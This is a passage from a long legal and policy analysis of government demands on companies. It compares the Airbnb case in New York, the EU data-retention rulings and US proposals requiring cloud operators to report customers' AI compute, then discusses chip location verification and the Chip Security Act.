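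| Light use | No exemption | Exempt if let for four days or fewer in the period |
| Platform's own fees | Reported | Not reported |
| Host's name, address and contact details | Reported | Reported |
| Penalty per listing | The greater of $1,500 or a year's fees | The same |

The changes made the law fit its purpose better. A host who rents out a spare room to two visitors while living in the apartment is probably acting lawfully, and under the amendment the reports no longer include her. But the law still does not require suspicion, and the council added no procedure for contesting a report before it was due. Engelmayer might well have objected to both, but he never ruled on the new version because Airbnb had dropped the case. Airbnb also kept its fee income out of the reports, which protected only Airbnb. In *A Message to Our New York City Hosts*, Airbnb recalled that it had gone to court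 over an ordinance that would "infringe on your privacy", but for hosts who rent out whole apartments, the settlement gave the city almost everything the ordinance had demanded.

### European operators refuse to store everyone's traffic data

In Europe, the disputed rules made companies keep data that the authorities might ask for later. An EU directive of 2006 required every member state to make telecom operators store traffic data (who contacted whom, when and for how long) and location data (which mobile mast a phone used) for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, for violating the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

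Sweden nevertheless kept its own storage duty, relying on a 2002 privacy directive, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-203/15, Tele2 Sverige* explains. The operator Tele2 stopped storing the data within days of the 2014 ruling and told the Swedish regulator. The regulator ordered it to start again, and Tele2 went to court. Swedish judges referred the dispute to the Court of Justice, which heard it together with a British case brought by individuals. On 21 December 2016 the Court ruled that EU law barred "general and indiscriminate" retention for fighting crime but allowed states to require targeted retention to fight serious crime (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data*, 2016). Tele2 (2016) announced the same day that it had won.

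Germany had meanwhile passed a less demanding law, which required operators to store traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, starting in July 2017. It excluded the content of messages, the websites customers visited and data from email services. Police needed a judge's permission to see the data and could use them only for particularly serious crimes, and operators had to protect them with strong encryption and log every access. SpaceNet, an internet provider, and Telekom Deutschland challenged the duty in Cologne and won in 2018. The government appealed, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether these limits and safeguards made the duty lawful under EU law. According to eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*, the duty had been on hold since 2017, so the operators did not have to store the data during the case.

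### Proportionality step by step

In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the safeguards were not enough. The 2002 directive makes confidentiality the rule, and states may depart from it only for listed purposes and only as far as strictly necessary. The court therefore weighed the seriousness of the intrusion against the importance of its purpose.

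The judges treated storage as an intrusion in its own right, even if nobody ever looks at the data. Strict rules on access could not remedy it, because access is a separate, later intrusion. The judges also assessed how serious the storage was by what this type of data *can* reveal. Ten weeks of call records and four weeks of location data could show where a person lives, whom she sees and what she does every day. Germany had exempted certain social and religious helplines, but its register of exempt bodies had only 1,300 entries. Operators still had to store the data of lawyers, doctors and journalists, along with practically everyone else's.

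The Court agreed that the length of storage was relevant, then rather abruptly held that the intrusion was serious regardless of the length. Four weeks of location data must reveal less than two years of it, but the judges were right that a month is long enough to reveal the routines of most people's lives. Germany also had to justify the intrusion, which is harder than showing that other countries did worse.

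The Court also ranked the purposes, with national security first, then serious crime and serious threats to public security, then crime in general. Only national security could justify storing everybody's traffic and location data.

| What operators may have to store | Purposes that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | National security, if the threat is genuine and present or foreseeable; for a limited, renewable period, with binding review by a court or independent body |
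| Traffic and location data for selected groups of people or places | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security |
| The IP address assigned to each internet connection | The same |
| The civil identity of every user | The same, and crime in general |
| Existing data that an authority orders them to preserve, known as a "quick freeze" | National security, serious crime |

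These permissions are broad. Targeted retention can cover everybody who uses a phone at an airport, at a railway station, or in a district with a high rate of serious crime, even if the police have no suspect. A state may also require shops to check and record the identity of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. A duty to record customers' identities is therefore much easier to defend in Europe than a duty to record their activities. The reasoning also depends on what data reveal about private life, so it would apply poorly to records about corporate customers.

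### Governments look for room

The first page of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Tele2 Sverige AB v Post- och telestyrelsen* (2016) shows that at least a dozen governments made submissions. Several returned in SpaceNet's case to argue for exceptions, and France said that only general retention works. The governments have a point, because a detective cannot consult records that nobody kept, and a quick freeze preserves only what the operator still has. The judges answered that police have other methods, and that the difficulty of defining a target did not entitle a state to require retention of everyone's records.

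The European Commission proposed treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court refused because crime is a permanent risk, whereas a security threat must rest on concrete circumstances. Denmark suggested letting police use data that operators had already stored for national security. The Court refused this too, because it would have let police get around the ban on storing such data to fight crime.

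On the day of the ruling, Germany's justice minister promised to overhaul the law, according to TRT World's *EU court rules against customers' data collection law in Germany* (2022). The Federal Administrative Court held in 2023 that the old duty could not apply. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to make providers keep IP addresses for three months, and the EU's Court of Justice allows this category of data to be retained. The Court had relaxed its position on IP addresses in 2024, in a French case about online copyright infringement. It accepted that states could require operators to store them to fight crime of any kind, provided the operators kept them strictly apart from other data so that nobody could build a profile of the user.

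The EU has not replaced the directive that the Court annulled in 2014, so national law still governs data retention in 2026, within limits the Court has set case by case. The Commission began preparing new EU-wide rules in 2025, but they would also have to comply with the Charter, which the annulled directive violated. The operators' challenges ended the storage of records of everyone's calls and movements for ordinary policing, and governments have since been reintroducing the kinds of retention that the Court still permits.

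### What these challengers had that Yahoo lacked

Yahoo lost in 2008 after a secret case in which the judges found the surveillance reasonable, relying on safeguards that Yahoo's lawyers had not read. The later challengers argued in public, and others could help them. Google and the US Chamber of Commerce were among those who filed briefs in *Patel* at the U.S. Supreme Court (*No. 13-1175*). Six sets of outsiders, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to Judge Engelmayer in the Airbnb case.

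The challengers also worked from the same facts as the government. In *Patel* the two sides agreed that police had inspected the motels' registers without consent or a warrant. In New York the most damaging facts came from the city, which had to disclose its 15 subpoenas and explain its fines in open court. The German government had to give its figure of 1,300 exempt bodies when a judge asked. None of these factual records was especially detailed, and Scalia complained that the motels had offered no facts about any particular search. But each side could challenge whatever the other relied on, which Yahoo could not do.

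The later courts also reviewed the rule itself, which the Court of Review had declined to do for Yahoo. *Patel*, decided seven years after Yahoo's case, made challenges to a whole statute somewhat easier, but it probably would not have changed the outcome for Yahoo. Sotomayor disregarded lawful searches only where the police did not need the ordinance to carry them out. Yahoo had conceded that the government could target foreigners abroad, and officials were relying on the Protect America Act to compel its help in doing so. The Act also let a provider petition a court, so it mostly avoided the defect that led the Supreme Court to strike down the hotel ordinance.

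### Was the government's interest just weaker?

A sceptic could say that procedure had little to do with the outcomes, because judges naturally defer more to a government trying to prevent terrorism, as in Yahoo's case, than to New York City trying to stop illegal holiday lets.

The European rulings are good evidence for the sceptic. The Court of Justice held that general retention of the same data by the same operators was unlawful for fighting serious crime but could be lawful for protecting national security. If Germany had faced a concrete threat and passed a temporary measure with independent review, SpaceNet might have lost.

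In *Patel*, by contrast, Los Angeles lost even though nobody disputed that it had a substantial interest in stopping child prostitution and human trafficking. The majority found that a hearing for the rare hotel that objected would burden the police very little, which can be true however important the purpose is. Even the European exception for national security has a time limit and requires an independent check on whether the threat exists.

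The New York case suggests that the two explanations partly overlap. The city described illegal rentals as a serious problem, but its claim looked weaker once the judge learned how seldom it had used its existing powers. Yahoo's judges accepted that warrants would cause harmful delay, but part of that passage is still secret, and nobody outside the government could ask how often such delays had happened. The government's interest in the Yahoo case may have looked stronger than the city's partly because it was harder to test.

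The government's purpose probably explains more of the difference in how much it may demand, while open procedure explains more of the difference in how it must make the demand. Justifying compute reporting by national security would therefore weaken Airbnb's winning argument far more than the motels'. But a legislature could more easily meet the motels' argument, largely by adding a clause that lets companies object before any penalty.

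## Cloud operators and duties to report on customers' compute

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed to make American cloud operators identify their foreign customers and report those training large AI models. No final version of that rule is publicly known. In November 2026 the department began to require licences for some of the same business. Both measures are based on the idea that an operator knows who rents its chips and how much computing they do, and that officials otherwise might not.

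### The operator as a regulator's helper

Developers of the largest AI models need tens of thousands of chips at once, and many rent them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud operators check who these customers are, as banks must do with theirs. Operators would keep records on customers whose use passed a threshold and report those that looked high-risk. Officials would adjust the threshold over time. The proposal has an advantage over restricting chip sales because an operator can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time, while a seller has little control over a chip once it has shipped.

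*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops the idea by giving cloud operators four roles. Operators would secure the systems they host, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules, for instance by suspending service. Securing systems also protects customers, but the other three roles would have the company act on the regulator's behalf. How much privacy customers lost would depend on what the company had to inspect.

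Heim and colleagues argue that operators already hold most of the necessary information and need not read a customer's code, data or model. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip averages 40 per cent of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second. That comes to about 10^26 operations, the threshold that US officials used in 2024. The billing records show the number of chips and the rental period, so the operator only has to estimate the average speed.

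Reporting only the number of chips rented and the dates would keep a customer's most sensitive material private, but a rival could still use those records to work out roughly when a new model was coming and how large it would be. Under the third-party doctrine, a developer has little claim to privacy in those records. A customer could also split its work between two operators, so that each saw only half of it. To catch that, officials would have to combine the operators' reports into a central register of who was computing what.

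Researchers have since looked for ways to check AI projects while revealing less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Heim and others consider security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They warn that such tools need protection against abuse and that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

### Three American measures

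Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, would receive the information under each of these measures.

| | Customer identification, proposed January 2024 | Models and clusters, proposed September 2024 | Remote access, in force November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreign customer opens an account; a foreign customer may be training a large AI model of concern | A training run above 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 a second | Chips will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries |
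| Information | Identity, payment and login records, which the operator keeps; details of the training run, which it reports | Planned activity, then answers about security, ownership of the model and safety tests | End user and end use, in a licence application |
| Secrecy | Operator must protect the records, and plan how to notify customers of disclosures | Officials keep answers confidential unless the President finds that this harms national defence | Officials generally keep licensing information confidential |
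| Maximum penalty | $250,000 before inflation or twice the transaction's value; for wilful violations, $1 million and 20 years in prison | For wilful refusal, $10,000 and a year in prison | $300,000 before inflation or twice the transaction's value; for wilful violations, $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Status, December 2026 | No final rule known | No final rule known; underlying order revoked | In force |

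None of the three would impose a gag like the one that came with a Section 702 directive. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the January proposal, which defined a customer identification programme partly by how the operator would "notify its customers about the disclosure of identifying information".

### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

Under the January proposal, an operator would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number before opening an account, even for a free trial. It would also have to record the IP address, date and time whenever the customer logged in or changed the account's settings. It would have to keep all this information for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The law firm Baker Botts noted that foreign companies reselling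 American cloud services would have to verify their customers too.

American customers were exempt, but an operator would have to check every customer to find out which ones were American. It would also have to check anyone who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. In practice, a small company in Ohio would have to show that it and its main owners were American before it could rent a server.

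The proposal mostly required operators to keep records, rather than report them. Investigators could already subpoena similar details from operators under the Stored Communications Act. The proposal aimed to ensure that the records existed and were accurate, which is sensible when criminals rent servers under false names, though a careful criminal could still use a stolen identity or a front company. The login records would reveal more than the rest because they show when and from where a customer worked, as well as who the customer was.

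The part about AI was a true reporting duty. An operator would have 15 days to tell BIS about any dealing with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* says the duty would apply when the operator had "knowledge" of the training, which included awareness that it was highly probable. An operator therefore could not safely protect its customers by choosing not to look at what they were doing. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* adds that Commerce could have restricted foreign customers' accounts.

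### Companies reporting on themselves

The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information about industries important to national defence. It applied to people and companies in the United States that trained very large models or acquired very large clusters. A cluster at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so its owner could use it for a reportable training run.

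These companies would notify BIS every quarter of anything planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks' work for one employee. Even if the estimate was several times too low, a large cloud operator would have had little reason to object on cost alone.

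An operator would have had to disclose its own clusters but not, initially, its customers. An American customer training a large model would have had to report for itself. A foreign company renting the same chips from abroad generally would not have, though the January proposal would have covered it. BIS could still have asked an operator who was renting its cluster, because it did not limit its follow-up questions to the listed topics, and the list itself included "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

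BIS had already used the Act once for this purpose, on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing or planning such models. No company is publicly known to have refused to answer or to have challenged the survey in court.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required Commerce to collect this information. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the September rule only as a proposal. The January proposal was less vulnerable to the revocation, because its customer-identification half was also based on Order 13984, which Trump had signed in 2021. A March 2025 presidential notice on govinfo marks Order 14110 as revoked, but not Order 13984. Commerce could therefore still finalise the identification rules, but it would probably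 need a new order to require the AI reports.

### Licences for remote access

BIS had long treated renting out a chip as different from exporting it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

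The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the company doing so knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12,000,000. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. For 8-bit operations, the threshold is about one sixty-seventh of the cluster size covered by the September 2024 proposal.

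A licence rule can make an operator investigate its customers almost as thoroughly as a reporting rule would. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and add up how much compute the relevant customers use, both within each data centre and across linked ones. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for European customers may need a licence before renting them to Chinese ones. Operators already providing significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

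The rule seems largely not to cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. The bills before Congress would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let Commerce directly control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let operators *voluntarily* tell Commerce about suspected misuse, with no fixed compute threshold. Operators may need this permission because the law on stored communications limits what they can tell the government about customers.

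The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would place the duty on developers instead of cloud operators. Developers using more than 10^26 operations would have to give the Department of Energy information about their models on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. All these bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

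### California, Europe, Britain and China

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the closest equivalent to Egan and Heim's proposal. The bill would have required cloud operators to record the identity and business purpose of any customer buying enough compute to train a very large model, give those records to the state's Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work. Operators that broke these rules would have faced civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report serious safety incidents but does not include SB 1047's duties on operators.

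The European Union also put the duty on developers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cloud operators have no matching duty to report their customers, so the Commission depends mainly on developers' honesty to learn of unannounced training runs.

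Britain has no comparable duty to report customers' compute. A cybersecurity bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 would make larger data centres report serious cyber incidents to regulators, but not what their customers are computing. China's Cybersecurity Law is in some ways broader than any of the American proposals. It requires network operators to check users' real identities for services such as internet access, and to give technical help to the police and security agencies, or risk fines or suspension. The law applies based on the type of service rather than the amount of compute, so it does not by itself give officials a list of large training runs.

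### What the industry told Commerce

Cloud operators and their trade associations objected to the January proposal in the spring of 2024, often on grounds of cost and effectiveness. Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024) reported that Microsoft wanted Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and reduce the data that operators had to collect. Collecting less data would also have helped customers' privacy, although Microsoft argued for it on grounds of efficiency. BSA, a software industry group, also asked for changes to the identification programme, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

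Privacy came up often, usually next to competitiveness. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, raised the "privacy, security, and global competitiveness" of American cloud services. It also said that the AI reports would damage public trust in American operators, a point several associations made in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies that signed the letter, said that concerns about privacy abroad could make American operators lose trust and business. The Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups and academics, was more directly concerned with users. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) questioned the proposed approach to collecting and disclosing information about them.

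SIIA wanted an "Abuse Deterrence Program", in which operators would follow good cybersecurity practices and cooperate with the government instead of collecting identity documents from every foreign customer. Commerce had offered to exempt operators with such programmes, but CCIA thought the exemption process had serious defects. SIIA's alternative might well protect more customers' privacy, since operators would concentrate on suspicious behaviour, but it would also give them more discretion over whom to watch. The associations also asked Commerce to consider the reports on AI in a separate rule, which would have delayed the reports but not ruled them out.

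CCIA also warned that Commerce risked exceeding the authority Congress had given it. This is the objection that could most easily become a lawsuit.

### Taking an ordinary rule to court

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets a company ask a judge to set aside a final rule. The company can argue that the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step, violated the Constitution, or failed to give a reasoned explanation. The company usually doesn't have to break the rule before suing. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading of it.

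The January proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions during a national emergency. The Act also expressly lets him require people to keep records of those transactions and report on them, which makes CCIA's argument harder to sustain. The argument is strongest where the proposal would cover purely American accounts. Commerce could correctly reply that an operator cannot identify its foreign customers without also checking its American ones, but that would not settle whether Congress authorized those checks.

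The Stored Communications Act offers a better argument against the AI reports, because an agency cannot use a regulation to authorize disclosures that the Act does not permit. Commerce could try to avoid this problem by requiring operators to obtain customers' consent in their terms of service, as New York did with Airbnb.

An operator would find it harder to argue that the September proposal exceeds the agency's powers. The Defense Production Act allows the President to require whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", including for studies of defence industries. Reports on the location and size of computing clusters fit the Act much better than reports on tests of a chatbot's influence on public opinion, which a judge might not see as relevant to supplying the armed forces.

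Industry groups also had a chance to influence both proposals before they became final, which no recipient of a secret directive has. This chance may be a more useful check than a lawsuit for a company that mainly wants a narrower rule.

### The export-control exemption

Providers cannot use most of these arguments against the November 2026 rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. BIS could therefore put the rule into effect first and take comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. A judge also cannot strike the rule down under the Administrative Procedure Act just because BIS explained it badly or ignored its costs.

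Courts make two exceptions. They will still hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly barred them, and they will sometimes intervene when officials act wholly outside their powers. A Chinese textile company relied on the second exception after the Commerce Department restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labour. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to block the restriction because the company had not shown that the department had violated a clear and specific command from Congress. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim a "Hail Mary pass", an American football term for a desperate throw that rarely works.

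The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because a long lawsuit could give a foreign buyer time to stockpile the disputed chips. But it also shields weaknesses in the rule from a judge who might otherwise examine them. BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Congress gave the main export-control powers to Commerce. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past data centre deals "contestable", and suggests that companies raise their concerns with the agency or in public comments. An operator accused of a violation would get a hearing before paying a civil penalty, but it would have to risk committing the violation first.

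The choice of statute therefore matters more than the wording of the questions. An operator could challenge the reasoning behind a customer report under the emergency powers law, but probably not under the export-control law. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export-control law, so the exemption would also cover direct controls on cloud services.

### Constitutional claims

An operator can argue that a demand for its own business records is an unreasonable search, and that it needs a chance to object before it faces a penalty. *Patel* and the Airbnb case support both arguments. The 2024 proposals described no special procedure for contesting a particular report. Commerce could probably fix this by adding one, or by using the Defense Production Act's subpoenas, which a company can contest before a judge enforces them.

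The amount of data would also matter. Reporting a few training runs above 10^26 operations resembles banks' reporting of large cash transactions, a requirement the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers* (1974) against the banks' own Fourth Amendment claims. BIS made a similar comparison when it noted that other industries already had to know their customers. Reporting every foreign customer each month would be more like New York's demand for nearly all of Airbnb's local bookings.

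A claim of compelled speech is probably weaker. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies express opinions, but a figure in a confidential report is very different from an opinion. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an appeals court rejected such a claim from an investment manager that had to report holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies have done better when a law made them take positions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation. An operator would have a similar argument only if it had to publish a judgement about how dangerous a customer's model was.

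### Compared with the right to petition

None of the American compute measures gives an operator an express right to petition against a particular demand, as Section 702 did.

| | Section 702 directive | Ordinary compute rule | Export-control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express right to petition | Yes | No | No |
| Can the judge review the agency's reasoning? | Only as far as it affects legality | Yes | Generally no |
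| Constitutional claims | Provider's and customers' | Mainly the operator's own | Mainly the operator's own |
| Deadline for a ruling | 30 days, which a judge can extend | None | None |
| Court | Secret | Open | Open |
| Government's evidence | Judge may read it without the provider | Usually available to the operator | Depends on the claim |

An operator's biggest disadvantage compared with Yahoo is that it cannot rely on its customers' rights, as Yahoo could because of the words "otherwise lawful". The Administrative Procedure Act has a somewhat similar provision, which requires courts to set aside rules that are "contrary to constitutional right". An operator could argue that this also covers its customers' rights, but judges usually apply the normal limits on asserting other people's rights.

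The data-centre company that won its challenge in 2022 also had the advantage that the relevant definition left out one of its services. The January 2024 proposal expressly covered companies that rent out "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". A large cloud operator could hardly claim to fall outside that definition, though a company that only houses other people's servers might.

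### Customers who know about the rule

An operator may not have to sue on its customers' behalf, because many of them could sue for themselves. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, who had to guess whether surveillance affected them, a developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would know that a published rule with a threshold of 10^26 required a report, what information the report would contain and who would receive it. If the developer had to supply that information or change its plans, it could also point to that burden.

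Such a customer would still need a good legal argument. An American developer could argue that the agency had exceeded its powers, a claim that does not require any privacy right in the operator's records. Foreign customers are in a weaker position, although the January proposal was aimed at them. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court said that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreign customers might still bring a claim under a statute. American customers who had to prove their nationality would have a more direct complaint about the identification rules, but few would pay a lawyer to avoid sending a copy of their company registration.

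Customers would lose much of this advantage if the duty depended on suspicion instead of a published threshold. Under the Cloud Security Act, an operator could report a customer it suspected of misuse, and the customer might never find out. American banks must already keep reports of suspicious transactions secret from the customers concerned. If Congress copied that rule along with the rest of the banking model, the operator would again be the only party outside government that knew about a report.

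## Chipmakers and duties to track their chips

A cloud operator knows where its chips are because it keeps them in its own buildings, but a chipmaker normally does not know where a chip is after selling it. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that US export law does not hold Nvidia liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless Nvidia has "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. Nvidia must look into warning signs, but it does not have to track every chip.

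A government can order a chipmaker to hand over its sales records, which show who first bought a chip but not where it is a year later or what it is computing. Officials can learn that only if the chip or its software reports back, so they would first have to make the company build that ability. Such a duty is closer to the British notice to Apple than to a Section 702 directive, which mostly concerned data that providers already held.

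This difference is narrowing. Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to supply lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips to them, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Officials could subpoena those lists, whatever Nvidia's reason for collecting them.

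### Turning a delay into a distance

The method that lawmakers and researchers discuss most relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works in five steps.

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip. Nvidia's recent AI chips already have one, which customers use to check that a chip is genuine.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
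3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.
5. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. Suppose a company has a licence to run chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is across the strait in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there could not arrive in much less than 20 milliseconds.

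| Fastest reply | Greatest possible distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | No |
| 15 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No |
| 25 milliseconds | 2,500 km | Yes, but it could also be in Johor on a slow connection |

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because congested networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign its answer all add delay and make the chip look further away than it is. Officials would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

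Even the 4-millisecond reply leaves a circle that includes Singapore, much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks can narrow the area to where their circles overlap. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Imprecision matters most near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and an ordinary connection might not be fast enough.

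Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private high-speed cables to make a distant chip seem close. That should work only if the server calculates distance using typical internet speeds. If it uses the physical maximum speed, no cable can help, but the circle in which the chip could be located is larger. Extracting a chip's secret key would be a much more effective attack, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then answer while the chip worked in Hainan. Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements.

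The method also cannot find a chip that is switched off, disconnected or still in a warehouse. It cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Johor would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

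### From location to use

A chip could report much more than its location. Software that monitors data centres commonly records each chip's temperature, power draw, errors and how busy it is. Thousands of linked chips that stay busy for weeks are probably training a large model, so a government could use records meant for maintenance to learn much of what it wanted from compute reporting, which it could not do with location signals alone.

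Some designs would restrict a chip's use as well as check its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions a chip that determines its own location and restricts its operation in a forbidden country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a secure processor alongside the chip that would enforce rules about its use. These designs are much more demanding than a timed signal, because a mistake or a stolen credential could stop a customer's work, not just reveal its location.

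### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (U.S. Congress, *S. 1705*, 2025) on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. As introduced, it would have given exporters 180 days to fit advanced chips with location verification. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if anyone diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it from its licensed location. The department could have kept a register of every covered chip abroad, with its current location and end user.

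Later drafts were less strict. A July draft let a "chip security mechanism" take several forms, including regular on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of its own chips, and timed signals. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August gave Commerce a year to impose the requirement. The bill still allowed several forms of mechanism when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

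The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose the mechanism, so the bill permits a capability duty without requiring one. If Commerce chose audits, Nvidia would have nothing to build, and the burden would fall mostly on the data centres that inspectors visited.

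The clause that creates the duty does not specify a fine. Commerce would most likely enforce the duty through the export-control regulations, so the maximum penalties would be the same as under the November 2026 remote-access rule.

Early in December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had agreed to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. The negotiators had not published the final text by 4 December, so the bill's deadlines and mechanisms could still differ from those in the committee's version. One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote use of such chips.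 The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and neither act would require chips to report anything.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia made its fullest public objection in August 2025, after the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned it on 31 July to explain whether the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator cited calls in Congress to require tracking and reports that the technology for tracking and remote shut-off was ready. Vietnam Star also reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features.

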